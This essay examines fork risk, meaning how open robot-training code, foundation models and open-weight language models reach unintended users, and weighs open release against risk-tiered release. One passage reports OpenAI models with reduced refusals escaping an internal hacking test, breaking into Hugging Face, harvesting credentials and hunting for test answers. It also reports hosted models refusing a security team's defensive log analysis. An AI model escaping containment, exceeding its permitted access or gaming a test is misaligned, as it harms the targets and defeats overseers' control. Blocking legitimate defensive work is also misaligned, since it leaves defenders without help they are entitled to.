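# Fork risk in robotics and AI: how open code, training pipelines and models reach unintended users

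## How robot and AI systems are copied without theft

Developers of robots and AI models publish a large share of their software, and anyone can download, change and use it. In 2021 researchers at ETH Zurich and the chipmaker NVIDIA released legged_gym, a package of code that trains simulated four-legged robots to walk. Unitree, a company in Hangzhou that sells robot dogs and humanoids, later built a training package on that code and published it as Unitree RL Gym so that its customers can train their own machines. The ETH code's licence allows such reuse, so nothing was stolen. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* that they released the code to speed up research on legged robots.

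Most lawful copying of robot and AI systems does no harm. Fork risk is the risk that a lawful copy gives a capability to people the original authors did not intend to reach, or drops the original's safeguards. An army, a competitor, a criminal or a careless hobbyist can download the same files as a graduate student, and the authors then have little control over how anyone uses them.

### The basic terms

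A repository is a published, downloadable store of code, model files or data, along with its history of changes. A fork is a copy of a project that someone else changes and maintains independently of the original. GitHub, the best-known code host, has a button for making forks and labels the copies made with it. For example, StarkitRobots' *Adoptation of Legged Gym project for ROS meetup workshop* adds a workshop exercise and its solution to code from an ETH repository, which is identified on the front page. An undated snapshot of the ETH lab's GitHub account, leggedrobotics, shows 383 forks of legged_gym. This is a minimum, because GitHub doesn't count copies that people download and upload under a new name.

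Besides code, people can copy trained models. Training a neural network produces weights, a long list of numbers that determine how the model behaves. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. The training pipeline is the code, settings, and data or simulator that together produce a trained model. Someone who has the weights can run the model as it is or fine-tune it, which means training it further to change what it does. Someone who has the pipeline can train new weights from scratch. A derivative is any model or program made from an earlier one by fine-tuning, merging, compressing or editing it. In robotics, the trained network is often a control policy, which turns a robot's sensor readings into motor commands.

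The licence determines whether a copy is lawful. A permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, allows almost any use as long as the copier keeps the copyright notices. A behavioural-use licence forbids listed uses, such as weapons or surveillance. Provenance is the evidence of where code or a model came from and how people changed it. Uploading a copy under a new name can remove all of this evidence, which a labelled fork preserves.

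Systems also spread through theft, leaks and distillation, which are easy to confuse with lawful copying. An intruder or employee who takes unpublished weights from a company's servers commits theft. In a leak, someone who is allowed to hold the files shares them without permission, and strangers can then download them as easily as an official release. Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, is in dispute because the technique is common but some companies' terms of service forbid using it to build a competitor.

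### What a release contains, and what the copier must find elsewhere

Releases described as "open" vary widely in how much they make available. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release, meaning that a developer makes a component available, from access, meaning that a particular person has the hardware, money, skill and documentation to use it. The paper is about generative AI, but the distinction fits robots even better, because no one can download a robot's body. A robot system has six layers.

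| Layer | What the copier gets | What the copier still has to supply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paper | The method, often with its key numbers | Working code, a simulator, engineering time |
| Hardware design | Drawings, parts lists, motor layouts | Parts, manufacturing, assembly, software |
| Control code | Programs that read sensors and drive motors | A compatible robot, calibration, testing |
| Simulator and reward code | A virtual robot and a rule for scoring its behaviour | A graphics card, training time, a real robot that matches the virtual one |
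| Data | Recordings or human demonstrations | A model, training code, computing time |
| Weights | A trained model, ready to run | A computer that can hold it and, for a robot, the right body and sensors |

Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, and Vincent Boulanin, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, estimate risk by ranking work by how "misuse ready" it is. In *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026), they argue that a theoretical paper is less misuse ready than a mature software package, since whoever wants to misuse the paper must first do the engineering. They add that publication alone does not make work usable, because even an expert may fail to get someone else's code running if it has not been tested and documented. The ranking is a sensible rule of thumb, but it can mislead for hardware, where a good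 description may be enough for a capable factory to make a copy. An MIT student published a master's thesis detailing the motors of a robot called Mini Cheetah and within six months found Chinese companies selling copies online, Martina reported for Reuters in August 2026.

Open-weight large language models are free to download, but the hardware needed to run the largest ones is expensive. Solaiman and colleagues calculated the requirements for running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, on one's own machines. In a compressed 8-bit form, it needs at least eight NVIDIA H100 processors, which cost about $200,000 at early-2025 prices, excluding servers. At its original precision, the cost rises to about $300,000. Full fine-tuning takes 3.25 terabytes of memory, although cheaper methods train only a small part of the model, sometimes with worse performance. A company or a state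 can pay these sums or rent the machines by the hour. A person with a laptop can still run a much smaller derivative, such as the 8-billion-weight distilled version of DeepSeek-R1.

A walking policy can have some two million times fewer weights than Llama. Unitree RL Gym's default network takes in 48 numbers, passes them through layers of 512, 256 and 128 units, and outputs 12 joint commands. It has roughly 190,000 weights, so almost any computer can run it. The copier still needs a machine with legs and permission to command its joints directly. For Spot, the robot dog made by Boston Dynamics, NVIDIA's *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* describes a researcher kit that includes a joint-level control interface. A trained policy is of no use on Spot without such an interface. The kit works much like an access tier, a level of access (from hosted use to free download) that a developer grants according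 to the risk or the user.

### From legged_gym to Unitree RL Gym

Engineers used to program walking robots by modelling the forces on each leg and computing where to place the feet. Reinforcement learning replaces much of that with trial and error. A simulated robot acts, a program scores the result, and the network changes slightly to favour whatever scored well. This training used to be slow. For four-legged robots on rough ground, Rudin and colleagues cite earlier projects that took between 12 and 120 hours. Their own pipeline took under 20 minutes on a single workstation graphics card, and under four minutes for flat ground.

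Most of the gain came from the simulator. Common physics simulators run on a computer's main processor, while the neural network trains on the graphics card, and moving data between the two wastes a lot of time. NVIDIA's Isaac Gym runs both on the graphics card, so thousands of copies of a robot can practise at once in one virtual landscape. Each copy receives a command to walk at a set speed and in a set direction. Fifty times a second, the policy reads the robot's speed, tilt, joint angles and previous action, plus 108 height measurements of the surrounding ground, and sets a target angle for every joint. A simple controller turns each target into a motor force.

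The reward code tells the program what counts as good walking. It adds up nine weighted terms, and the most important one scores how closely the robot follows its commanded velocity:

reward = exp(−‖v\* − v‖² / 0.25)

Here v\* is the commanded horizontal velocity and v the actual one, in metres per second. A perfect match earns 1, a miss of 0.1 m/s earns 0.96, and a miss of 0.5 m/s earns 0.37. A robot that stands still when told to walk at 1 m/s earns about 0.02. Other terms subtract points for bouncing, wasteful motor force, jerky movement and knocking the knees or shins against things, and one adds points for longer steps. No term specifies a gait. The policy settled on a trot in every run, but often with a dragging leg or an odd body height, so the researchers had to tune the weights of the terms to get a policy fit for a real robot. Finding those weights takes many training runs, and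 much of what a training repository gives away is the result of this kind of work, which others can copy in seconds.

The simulation runs 4,096 robots, and each takes 24 time steps, about half a second of walking, before the network updates, for a total of 98,304 samples per update. The full run of 1,500 updates uses about 147 million samples, equal to about 34 days of continuous walking by one robot. The terrain gets harder as the robots improve, like levels in a video game. A robot that crosses its patch starts next time on steeper slopes or taller stairs, with steps up to 20 centimetres high.

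No simulator matches the real world exactly, so the pipeline varies the simulated conditions. Each simulated robot gets its own ground friction, from 0.5 to 1.25. Every ten seconds the program pushes the robot, changing its speed by up to 1 m/s in each horizontal direction, and it also adds noise to the robot's sensor readings. A policy that stays upright across all these conditions is more likely to stay upright on a real floor whose friction nobody has measured.

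The update uses Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method, which shifts the network's weights in the direction that raises the expected reward. During training the policy acts with some randomness, so robots in the same situation try slightly different movements. A second network, the critic, predicts how much reward a robot will collect from its current situation. The update makes a movement more likely if it turns out better than the critic predicted and less likely if it turns out worse. PPO also limits each change, because shifting a movement's probability more than about 20 percent from its old value brings no further gain in the training objective. This keeps one lucky batch from ruining the policy.

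When training ends, the program saves the policy to a file, and the engineers copy it to the robot's onboard computer, where the policy receives real sensor readings instead of simulated ones. Rudin and colleagues sent the policy's output to the motors of their ANYmal C robot without further filtering or checks. The robot climbed and descended stairs, but its map of the ground was worse than the simulated one, so they capped its commanded speed at 0.6 m/s.

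Unitree's version keeps this design and many of the original numbers. A Chinese-language walkthrough of the code, *【宇树机器人强化学习】(四)* ("Unitree Robot Reinforcement Learning, Part 4"), shows the folder structure and the main settings file. The core folder is still named legged_gym and has its own licence file. The training program also relies on rsl_rl, the ETH lab's library for the learning algorithm, which Unitree tells owners of its G1 humanoid to download directly from the lab's account. Unitree's customers therefore depend on both the copy of ETH's code that Unitree maintains and the lab's original library.

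| Setting | Rudin and colleagues | Unitree RL Gym |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated robots | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Steps per robot before each update | 24 | 24 |
| Updates in a full run | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| PPO limit on each change | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Divisor in the velocity reward | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Ground friction | 0.5 to 1.25 | 0.5 to 1.25 |
| Time between shoves | 10 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Weight of the penalty for bouncing | 4 | 2 |
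| Terrain | Slopes, stairs, obstacles | Flat ground |

Several of these numbers are arbitrary, so two teams would be very unlikely to choose all of them independently. The differences are harder to interpret because the ETH lab may have changed some settings between the paper and the code that Unitree copied.

Adapting the pipeline to a new robot body takes few changes. In Unitree's repository, a shared base folder holds the general code, and each robot has its own folder. The folder for the Go2, a robot dog, contains a single settings file with the robot's starting pose, joint parameters and reward weights. The program also needs a description of the robot's shape, masses and joints, which Unitree publishes for all of its robots. The training script stays the same. According to the documentation of LeggedGym-Ex, another derivative of the ETH code, the job takes six steps, and the fastest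 way is to copy an existing robot's files and edit them.

The original paper had already shown how little might need editing. The same settings worked unchanged for an older ANYmal model and for an ANYmal C with an arm on its back. For Unitree's own A1, which weighs a quarter as much and has differently arranged legs, Rudin and colleagues removed their model of the ANYmal's motors, lowered the joint stiffness and the penalty on motor force, and changed the default pose. The two-legged robot Cassie needed one extra reward, for standing on a single foot. They tested these other robots only in simulation, so the result shows that the pipeline transfers easily between simulated robots, but not how much work each physical robot would take.

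The training hardware is within a hobbyist's budget. *G1 Locomotion* (2026), a write-up by an independent developer, describes training a walking policy for the 29-joint G1 humanoid in about four hours on one RTX 3090, a gaming graphics card. The developer used unitree_rl_lab, a newer Unitree repository that runs on NVIDIA's Isaac Lab simulator, again with 4,096 robots. The companion *RL Training Guide* puts the first usable walking at around update 1,000 of 7,200, or a little over half an hour into the run if the updates were evenly spaced. By the end, the simulated robot completed 99.8 percent of its trials without falling, though real floors are harder to walk on.

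The figures for other robots are similar. NVIDIA reports that training a Spot policy to walk on flat ground takes about four hours on an RTX 4090, and that policy transferred to the physical robot. LimX Dynamics' *TRON1 RL Training & Deployment Guide(Isaac Gym)* (2026) recommends an RTX 3080 or better for training the TRON1 robot with the company's own legged-gym repository.

The G1 example also shows why working code is more useful to a copier than a description. The developer's two pages list different reward weights. The main velocity term has a weight of 2.0 on one page and 1.0 on the other, and the bonus for staying upright is 2.0 on one page and 0.15 on the other. Someone rebuilding the system from the prose would have to guess which set produced the walk, while someone who downloads the repository gets a working settings file.

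### How robot foundation models shorten the work

Even with a good pipeline, someone copying a robot still has to train a policy. Walking is among the easier skills to train because a formula can score it. Nobody has an equally neat formula for folding a shirt, so for tasks done with the hands, developers mostly use imitation learning, in which people steer the robot through a task many times and a network learns to reproduce what they did. Collecting those demonstrations is slow and expensive.

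A robot foundation model spares copiers much of the work of training a model from scratch. The developer trains one large network on demonstrations of many tasks, often from many kinds of robot, and releases the weights. A copier then fine-tunes it with a smaller set of examples. The best-known open projects include openpi, a repository from the company Physical Intelligence, and GR00T, NVIDIA's family of models for humanoids. LeRobot, a software library from the model-sharing company Hugging Face, provides common tools for recording data, training models and running them on different machines.

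LeRobot's page for the *Unitree G1* shows how far this can go. A user can make the humanoid walk by naming a ready-made controller, such as a GR00T locomotion controller, in one line of settings, without the four hours of training in the earlier example. For the hands, Unitree publishes demonstration datasets recorded on the G1, trained imitation-learning models, and a framework based on LeRobot for collecting data, training models and testing them on the real robot. Together these cover most of the layers in the table for one commercially available machine, and the buyer supplies the robot and a computer.

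Unitree has also released foundation models. In 2025 it published UnifoLM-WMA-0, which Yicai Global's *China's Unitree Open-Sources World Model to Advance Robotics Ecosystem* describes as a "world model". It predicts, as video, how a scene will change when the robot moves, then turns the predicted movements into limb actions. Unitree's GitHub page also lists UnifoLM-VLA-0, which links camera images and spoken or written instructions to actions for humanoids. A 2026 successor, UnifoLM-WLA-1.0, handles 64 tabletop and mobile tasks with a single set of weights, according to 0dev's *Unitree Robotics Open-Sources UnifoLM-WLA-1.0 Humanoid Robot Foundation Model*. The task count is best read as the scope of the release, because it doesn't measure how often the robot fails and 0dev is a minor site.

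Righetti and Boulanin expect such models to become steadily more "misuse-ready", because a model that works across many bodies and sensors takes less engineering to redirect. The examples above support the premise about engineering effort, but they do not show that anyone with bad intentions has taken advantage of it. The remaining work can also be difficult. The *RL Training Guide* warns that a policy trained for one version of the G1 needs the same joints in the same order, the same starting pose and the same motor settings, and that a file for a similar-looking G1 with a locked waist or 23 joints will not work. Such mismatches caused most of its author's early trouble. General models are meant to remove this obstacle, and how well they do so matters more for fork risk than their benchmark scores.

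### Capability flows out, flaws flow in

One of the two risks of copying is what a release lets other people do. An unintended user is someone who obtains a published system lawfully and uses it in a way its developers did not plan for or would reject. For example, a walking policy takes a speed and a heading as input, so whoever supplies them decides where the robot goes and for what purpose. Such technology is dual-use, meaning it has a good intended use and a harmful unintended one. Many writers on arms control use the term more narrowly, for anything with both civilian and military uses, and the two definitions do not always cover the same cases. Righetti and Boulanin note that ROS, a widely used set of open robot software with civilian origins, now has a military branch called ROS-M, and they caution that military use is not necessarily misuse.

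An unwelcome use of released code may have been possible without the release, so the relevant measure is marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do. For legged_gym, this depends on who is copying. A well-funded robotics company could have trained walking policies in 2021 by slower methods, so the release probably only saved it time and money. A single developer with a gaming graphics card who could not have written the pipeline got the whole capability from the download.

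A copier can also take in flaws along with the useful parts. Rudin and colleagues found a harmless example in the tools they used. During training, a simulated robot's trial can end because it fell or because time ran out. The critic should treat the two cases differently, since a robot that was still upright would have gone on earning reward. Gym, the standard interface between simulators and learning programs, did not distinguish between them, and popular software built on it ignored the difference. Handling it correctly raised the total reward by roughly 10 to 20 percent. Developers who used the standard tools missed that gain, most of them presumably without knowing it.

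Unitree RL Gym's settings file devotes 60 percent of the training terrain to stairs. According to *【宇树机器人强化学习】(四)*, those settings have no effect, because the program always builds a flat floor. Someone who read only the file could send a robot up a staircase, wrongly believing it had trained on stairs. Flaws can also be deliberate, as when unknown attackers tried to put a backdoor into XZ Utils, a tool distributed with Linux.

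The two directions need different remedies. When capability flows out, the people at risk are mostly third parties, and the authors can do most to protect them before publishing. When flaws flow in, the copier and anyone near the copier's robot are at risk, and the authors can still help after publication by releasing a fix, but it has to reach the copies. Unitree has G1 owners install version 1.0.2 of the ETH learning library, so owners who follow the instructions don't get anything the lab fixed in later versions.

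## The case for publishing code and models openly

People who publish robot code or model weights usually know that some copies will reach users they did not intend. They argue that the benefits of openness outweigh the harm those users may do, and that keeping their own work closed would prevent little of it. In July 2026 much of the technology industry made this case to US policymakers in an open letter hosted by Microsoft, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). According to Microsoft, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Hugging Face. The signatories admit that weights, once released, are "beyond the original developer's control", but reject prohibition as the remedy.

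Advocates of openness argue that scientists can check published work and build on it, that outsiders can find its flaws, that defenders need tools no supplier can refuse them or take away, and that closing one source achieves little while others keep publishing.

### Reproducible science and faster progress

Published code lets readers of a robotics paper check whether the robot walked as described, instead of taking it on trust. Experiments on large language models can be hard to repeat because most people use the models through a company's servers, and companies regularly retire old ones. Nobody can repeat an experiment on a retired model, as Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). Downloaded weights stay the same for as long as someone keeps the file. Some research, such as interpretability (the study of what happens inside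 a network), also needs the weights themselves.

Copying also saves money. A university that downloads the weights of Meta's Llama 2 models avoids the cost of training them, which Kapoor and colleagues put at around $6 million, or 3.3 million hours of processor time at $1.80 an hour. In robotics, ETH Zurich's walking code now trains machines that the lab didn't build, including Unitree's humanoids. Even some robotics researchers who worry about military misuse oppose secrecy.

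Weights alone don't make a result reproducible, though. Researchers need the training data to trace the source of a model's bias or check whether the data included the test questions, but most developers of open models don't release it. By this measure, legged_gym is more open than most language models, because the simulator generates the training data and anyone with a suitable graphics card can repeat the whole run.

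### Outside inspection

The letter's signatories say open-source software showed that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity", and they expect the same of AI. Outsiders who have the weights can test a model much as an attacker would, with the same public tools, instead of sending it questions through a company's website. They can also compare a developer's claims with the model's actual behaviour. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) makes both points. The safety organisation Concordia AI wrote it with Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models.

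But publishing code or a model does not mean that anyone will examine it. The time-limit error that Rudin and colleagues described was in popular public software, and most of its users presumably never noticed. Model weights are harder to inspect than code. A good programmer can read a reward function and see what it does, but nobody can read billions of numbers that way, so finding a flaw takes experiments, computing time and someone willing to pay for both. Flaws in open models are also harder to fix, because a fix helps only those who install it, whereas a company that hosts a model can correct it for every user at once.

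Advocates can reply that a closed system gets even less outside scrutiny. The signatories note that closed models can also fail, in ways that outsiders cannot detect. This is a good answer for accidental flaws, because an imperfect inspection is better than none. It is a much weaker answer for deliberate misuse, since discovering that a model can help a criminal does not stop the criminal from using it.

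### Defenders and the Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face is the best recent example of a defender that needed an open model. Between 9 and 13 July 2026, an autonomous AI system broke into part of the company's network through a malicious dataset. It collected passwords and other credentials and moved through several internal computer clusters. The security team then had to use a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what the intruder had done.

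Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the team first sent the attack log to leading commercial models. The log was full of attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. According to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work. So the team ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on its own machines and used it to reconstruct the timeline, identify the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. This analysis took hours rather than the usual days, and it kept the attack data and credentials on the company's systems.

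Five days after that disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruder was a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. The company had reduced the models' usual refusals for an internal test of hacking ability. The models had escaped from the test and were looking for its answers.

The case shows that an investigator may have to handle the same material as an attacker, with no time to ask a supplier for permission. It does not show that open weights are the only solution. OpenAI afterwards admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme, which lets approved defenders use its models for security work. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* attributes the refusals to a missing identity check, because the supplier could not verify that the logs came from Hugging Face's own systems. This explanation is plausible, although OpenMined is a non-profit that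 develops technology for such checks and so has a stake in it. If Hugging Face had already had trusted access on 9 July, the hosted models might well have been sufficient. But the company would still have had to send sensitive data to the supplier, which could still have withdrawn access.

Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, said the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advised other defenders to vet a capable model and have it ready on their own machines before an incident.

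Attackers can download GLM-5.2 as easily as defenders can, so one successful defence doesn't settle which side gains more from open models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. He fears, for example, that a capable model could help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. Defenders are better placed in software, where they can often install a fix within days. The argument that openness helps defenders is weaker for robots. A laboratory could study a walking policy to find out what makes the robot fall over, but having the code would not make a security guard much safer from the robot.

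### When others publish anyway

Anthropic gives only selected users access to Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026) reports that Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, thinks this achieves little because "open models are available anyhow". Whether he is right depends on the restricted model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond that of models people can already download.

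In 2023, a group at MIT reported that open language models could supply information useful for making pandemic viruses, and it recommended against the spread of model weights. The group had not checked what people could find on the web. Stanford HAI's *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) reports that RAND and OpenAI later compared people who had a language model with people who had only the internet, and neither found that the first group did significantly better.

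Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, called marginal risk the critical question, and two months later Kapoor and colleagues published the first full test for it. It has six steps:

1. **Threat.** Name the harm, who would cause it and what resources they have. A lone hacker and a state need separate analyses.
2. **Existing risk.** Estimate how much of this harm occurs without the release.
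3. **Existing defences.** List what already limits the harm, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. **Marginal risk.** Work out what the release adds, compared with existing tools and with a closed version of the same model. The closed version's safeguards may also fail, so nobody should assume that it is safe.
5. **Ease of defence.** Ask whether people could build new defences, perhaps with the released model itself.
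6. **Uncertainty.** State the assumptions, so that others can see where they disagree.

Kapoor and colleagues worked through two examples, one of which was the automated search for weaknesses in software. Hackers already had good tools for this in early 2024, defenders could use the same tools, and there was no known case of criminals succeeding with an open model. The researchers judged the marginal risk to be low, assuming that better models would not upset the balance between attack and defence.

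The other example was sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had long made these with Photoshop, and a bot using older techniques had produced over 100,000 of them, all of women. But once an open image model has been fine-tuned on one person, someone with no skill can make as many pictures of that person as they like on a laptop. Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk here and no easy defence.

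The benefits and harms of openness often fall on different people. Designers and software companies benefit from a free image model, while a woman whose face appears in a fake picture gets nothing from it. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their test provides no way to weigh one person's benefit against another's harm. They propose removing such images, and models specially adapted to make them, from the platforms that distribute them. Advocates also point out that closing models harms other people, such as speakers of small languages that no large company serves. Both replies are reasonable, but neither does much for someone whose picture is circulating on a private channel that no moderator can see.

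The test was written for foundation models, but it also works for a robot repository. For example, we can ask what legged_gym would add to a small group's ability to make a shop-bought robot dog carry something dangerous across rough ground.

| Step | Answer for legged_gym |
| --- | --- |
| Threat | A few people with some programming skill, a gaming graphics card and one robot |
| Existing risk | Robot dogs already come with walking software from the manufacturer, and drones and wheeled vehicles can also carry loads. |
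| Existing defences | The price of the robot, manufacturers' limits on direct control of the joints, criminal law |
| Marginal risk | Low if the manufacturer's software can handle the ground. Higher if it can't, because the group probably could not have written the training pipeline. |
| Ease of defence | Hard in the code, since a walking policy has no information about the robot's purpose. Easier where people buy robots, or at the place under threat. |
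| Uncertainty | How well the manufacturer's software copes with rough ground, and how soon general robot models will make the pipeline unnecessary |

The answer also depends on when the repository is closed, because others have copied the code since 2021. If ETH Zurich deleted it today, the group could use Unitree's version or one of several others, so deleting it would achieve almost nothing. Huang's argument therefore holds for legged_gym now.

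The argument that a capability was already available is less convincing as a general rule, because every publisher after the first can truthfully make it. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up to a large one over many releases, even if each looks acceptable on its own. OpenAI's assessment of its open-weight gpt-oss models shows how this could happen. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains that the company gave extra weight to "differential harm", the change in malicious capability relative to existing technology. Its comparison included open models from three Chinese developers. If those developers then measure their next models against gpt-oss, the baseline will rise with every round, and no single release will look dangerous. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers also review the cumulative trend periodically.

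### What the US government concluded in 2024

In October 2023 President Biden ordered a report on open-weight models from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. The agency published the report in 2024 and organised it around marginal risk. According to OpenMined's summary, the report recommended against restricting open weights at that time but left open the option of restricting them later if specific risks justified it.

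In the *Public Safety* chapter of its report, NTIA found that no model then available, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. It considered the added risk of cyberattacks unclear. It thought attackers might gain most in the near term in phishing and similar tricks, and that many hackers might keep using tools that already worked.

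Models have improved a great deal since 2024, when NTIA was discussing phishing emails. By August 2025 OpenAI was treating one of its closed products, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, its category for models that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. In July 2026 the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face found previously unknown vulnerabilities and combined several of them in the attack, without access to the company's source code.

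Open models are not far behind those closed models. In June 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the open model GLM-5.2 a score of 51 on its general index, against 60 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (Louie, *TAI #210*). The previous GLM model, released ten weeks earlier, had scored 40. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open model that competes with Fable 5 in some coding tests (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *As Washington panics about Chinese AI*). A general index does not measure hacking ability, so these figures don't show exactly how dangerous the open models are.

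Policymakers can no longer rely on NTIA's factual findings from 2024, although its method is still sound. A new assessment would also need a new baseline, because criminals can misuse today's closed models too, by getting around their safeguards. The marginal risk of open weights has therefore not necessarily grown as fast as the models' abilities.

### The statements of July 2026

The release of Kimi K3 led US officials to consider restricting Chinese open models, and the industry letter was partly a response. Its signatories asked for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, shared datasets and testing tools, and no "premature restrictions" on open models. They do want some limits, namely protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and targeted legal and commercial measures against companies that unlawfully extract value from closed models, as long as ordinary distillation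 remains allowed.

Huang, who led the letter, told Axios that American companies should be free to use Chinese models. His conditions are mostly about how companies use them. They should run the models in sandboxes, which limit what a program can reach, and anyone who violates privacy or breaks a contract should face the consequences. He also said developers should make powerful models safe through testing and rapid fixes instead of restricting them from the start. He was talking about Mythos as a hosted service, where a fix reaches everyone. Once people have downloaded a model, the developer can't ensure that a fix reaches every copy.

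Anthropic was the only leading US developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). In his statement of 27 July, Amodei wrote that the company had never called for a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using them would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked instead for tighter controls on the sale of advanced chips to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He said the testing would have to be global to work, and that China might agree because biological weapons threaten China too.

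Both companies have money at stake. Huang said that wider use of AI means "you'll have to sell a lot more NVIDIA computers". Anthropic sells access to closed models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics such as the Trump administration adviser David Sacks say closer scrutiny of open models could protect such companies from competition. These interests are a reason to check the arguments carefully, but they don't show that either side is wrong.

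Amodei and the signatories disagree mainly about when to act. Amodei wants tests before release, while the signatories prefer protections based on demonstrated harm. Waiting is a problem because nobody can undo a publication, and copies may be on thousands of computers by the time someone has demonstrated the harm. A developer who keeps a model closed can still release it later.

Advocates answer that permanence is part of what makes open models useful, because it guarantees that a scientist can repeat an experiment and that a security team will still have its tools next year. They add that intruders can steal closed models. These replies are strong enough for a model well behind the most capable ones, because holding it back would prevent little harm. They are much weaker for a model that offers dangerous help no one else provides, because a mistaken release can't be undone, while testing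 the model first delays its benefits by some months.

Z.ai, whose GLM-5.2 had helped Hugging Face, released its next model more cautiously. Citing dual-use risks, the company first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings and then offered hosted access more widely, according to Tse and colleagues. It published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

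## The case for limiting access by level of risk

Some people would keep most code and models free to download and limit only the releases with a high risk of serious harm. They do not want to restrict publication by law. Z.ai's gradual release of GLM-5.3 fits this view.

Supporters of limiting access by level of risk treat openness as a scale. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, a December 2025 brief on Chinese open-weight models, describes a gradient from models that nobody outside the developer can use to models that anyone can download. A publisher can choose a different point on the scale for each release. Since nobody can undo a publication, supporters prefer to start cautiously when a release could do great harm.

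### Why robotics has no screening like biology's

Righetti and Boulanin make the case for limiting access by level of risk in robotics. They want papers, software and teaching material to stay open and think indiscriminate closure would be very damaging. But they point out that other fields with dual-use work have checks that robotics lacks. Governments regulate who may do certain nuclear and biological research, where, and whether they may publish it. Biologists have also added their own checks. For example, bioRxiv and medRxiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, screen submissions for material that could endanger health or security.

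Roboticists face nothing comparable when they post a paper on the preprint server arXiv or upload code to GitHub. Nobody rewards them for assessing the risks first, and few engineering degrees teach students how.

Righetti and Boulanin give three reasons to worry about this. First, they think any motivated person or group could build a crude mobile weapon from open software and shop-bought parts, whereas nuclear and biological weapons take resources that few besides states have. Second, roboticists will face questions about misuse whether or not they are prepared, for instance when export rules cover their work or a funder asks for an impact assessment. Third, guidance written for generative AI only partly fits robots, because a robot makes decisions while moving among people and objects.

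The worry about home-made weapons is more convincing for small drones, which are cheap and easy to fly, than for legged robots. Biology's methods for screening papers may also be hard to apply to robotics. Biology reviewers can check for named pathogens and known types of dangerous experiment, but robotics reviewers would have fewer clear signs to look for, because the code that steadies a camera drone in the wind works equally well on an armed one.

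### Scoring a release

Righetti and Boulanin would therefore judge each release by how likely misuse is and how much harm it could do. Likelihood depends partly on the subject, since research on swarms is more useful to an attacker than research on surgery. It also depends on how mature the work is, how much expertise someone needs to reuse it, and the form in which it is published. For example, a compiled library that exposes only a few functions is harder to repurpose than full source code. To estimate the harm, an assessor asks who or what would suffer, whether the damage would be local and happen once or recur on a large scale, and whether the misuse would cause it directly or indirectly.

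To combine the two estimates, they suggest a common tool, the risk matrix. The assessor scores likelihood and severity from 1 (low) to 3 (high) and multiplies them. Their example labels the results as follows:

| | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Likelihood 1** | 1, Low | 2, Low | 3, Medium |
| **Likelihood 2** | 2, Low | 4, Medium | 6, High |
| **Likelihood 3** | 3, Medium | 6, High | 9, High |

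The caption groups the scores differently from the matrix. In the caption, 1 to 3 is low risk, which may need no action, 4 to 6 is medium risk, which needs measures to reduce it, and 6 to 9 is high risk, which needs drastic reduction or no release at all. A score of 3 is medium in the matrix but low in the caption, and a score of 6 is both medium and high in the caption. Bands of 1 to 2, 3 to 4 and 6 to 9 would match the matrix's labels.

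The mismatch can determine whether a real project needs safeguards. Righetti and Boulanin don't score any repositories, so the scores here are illustrative. The control code for a surgical robot is unlikely to be misused (1), because an attacker would need both the machine and access to a patient. An assessor who compares one injured patient with the worst harm robots could do might rate the severity at 2, for a total of 2, which is low under both the matrix and the caption. Another assessor might give any possible death the top severity. The total is then 3, and the matrix calls for safeguards while the caption may allow release without any.

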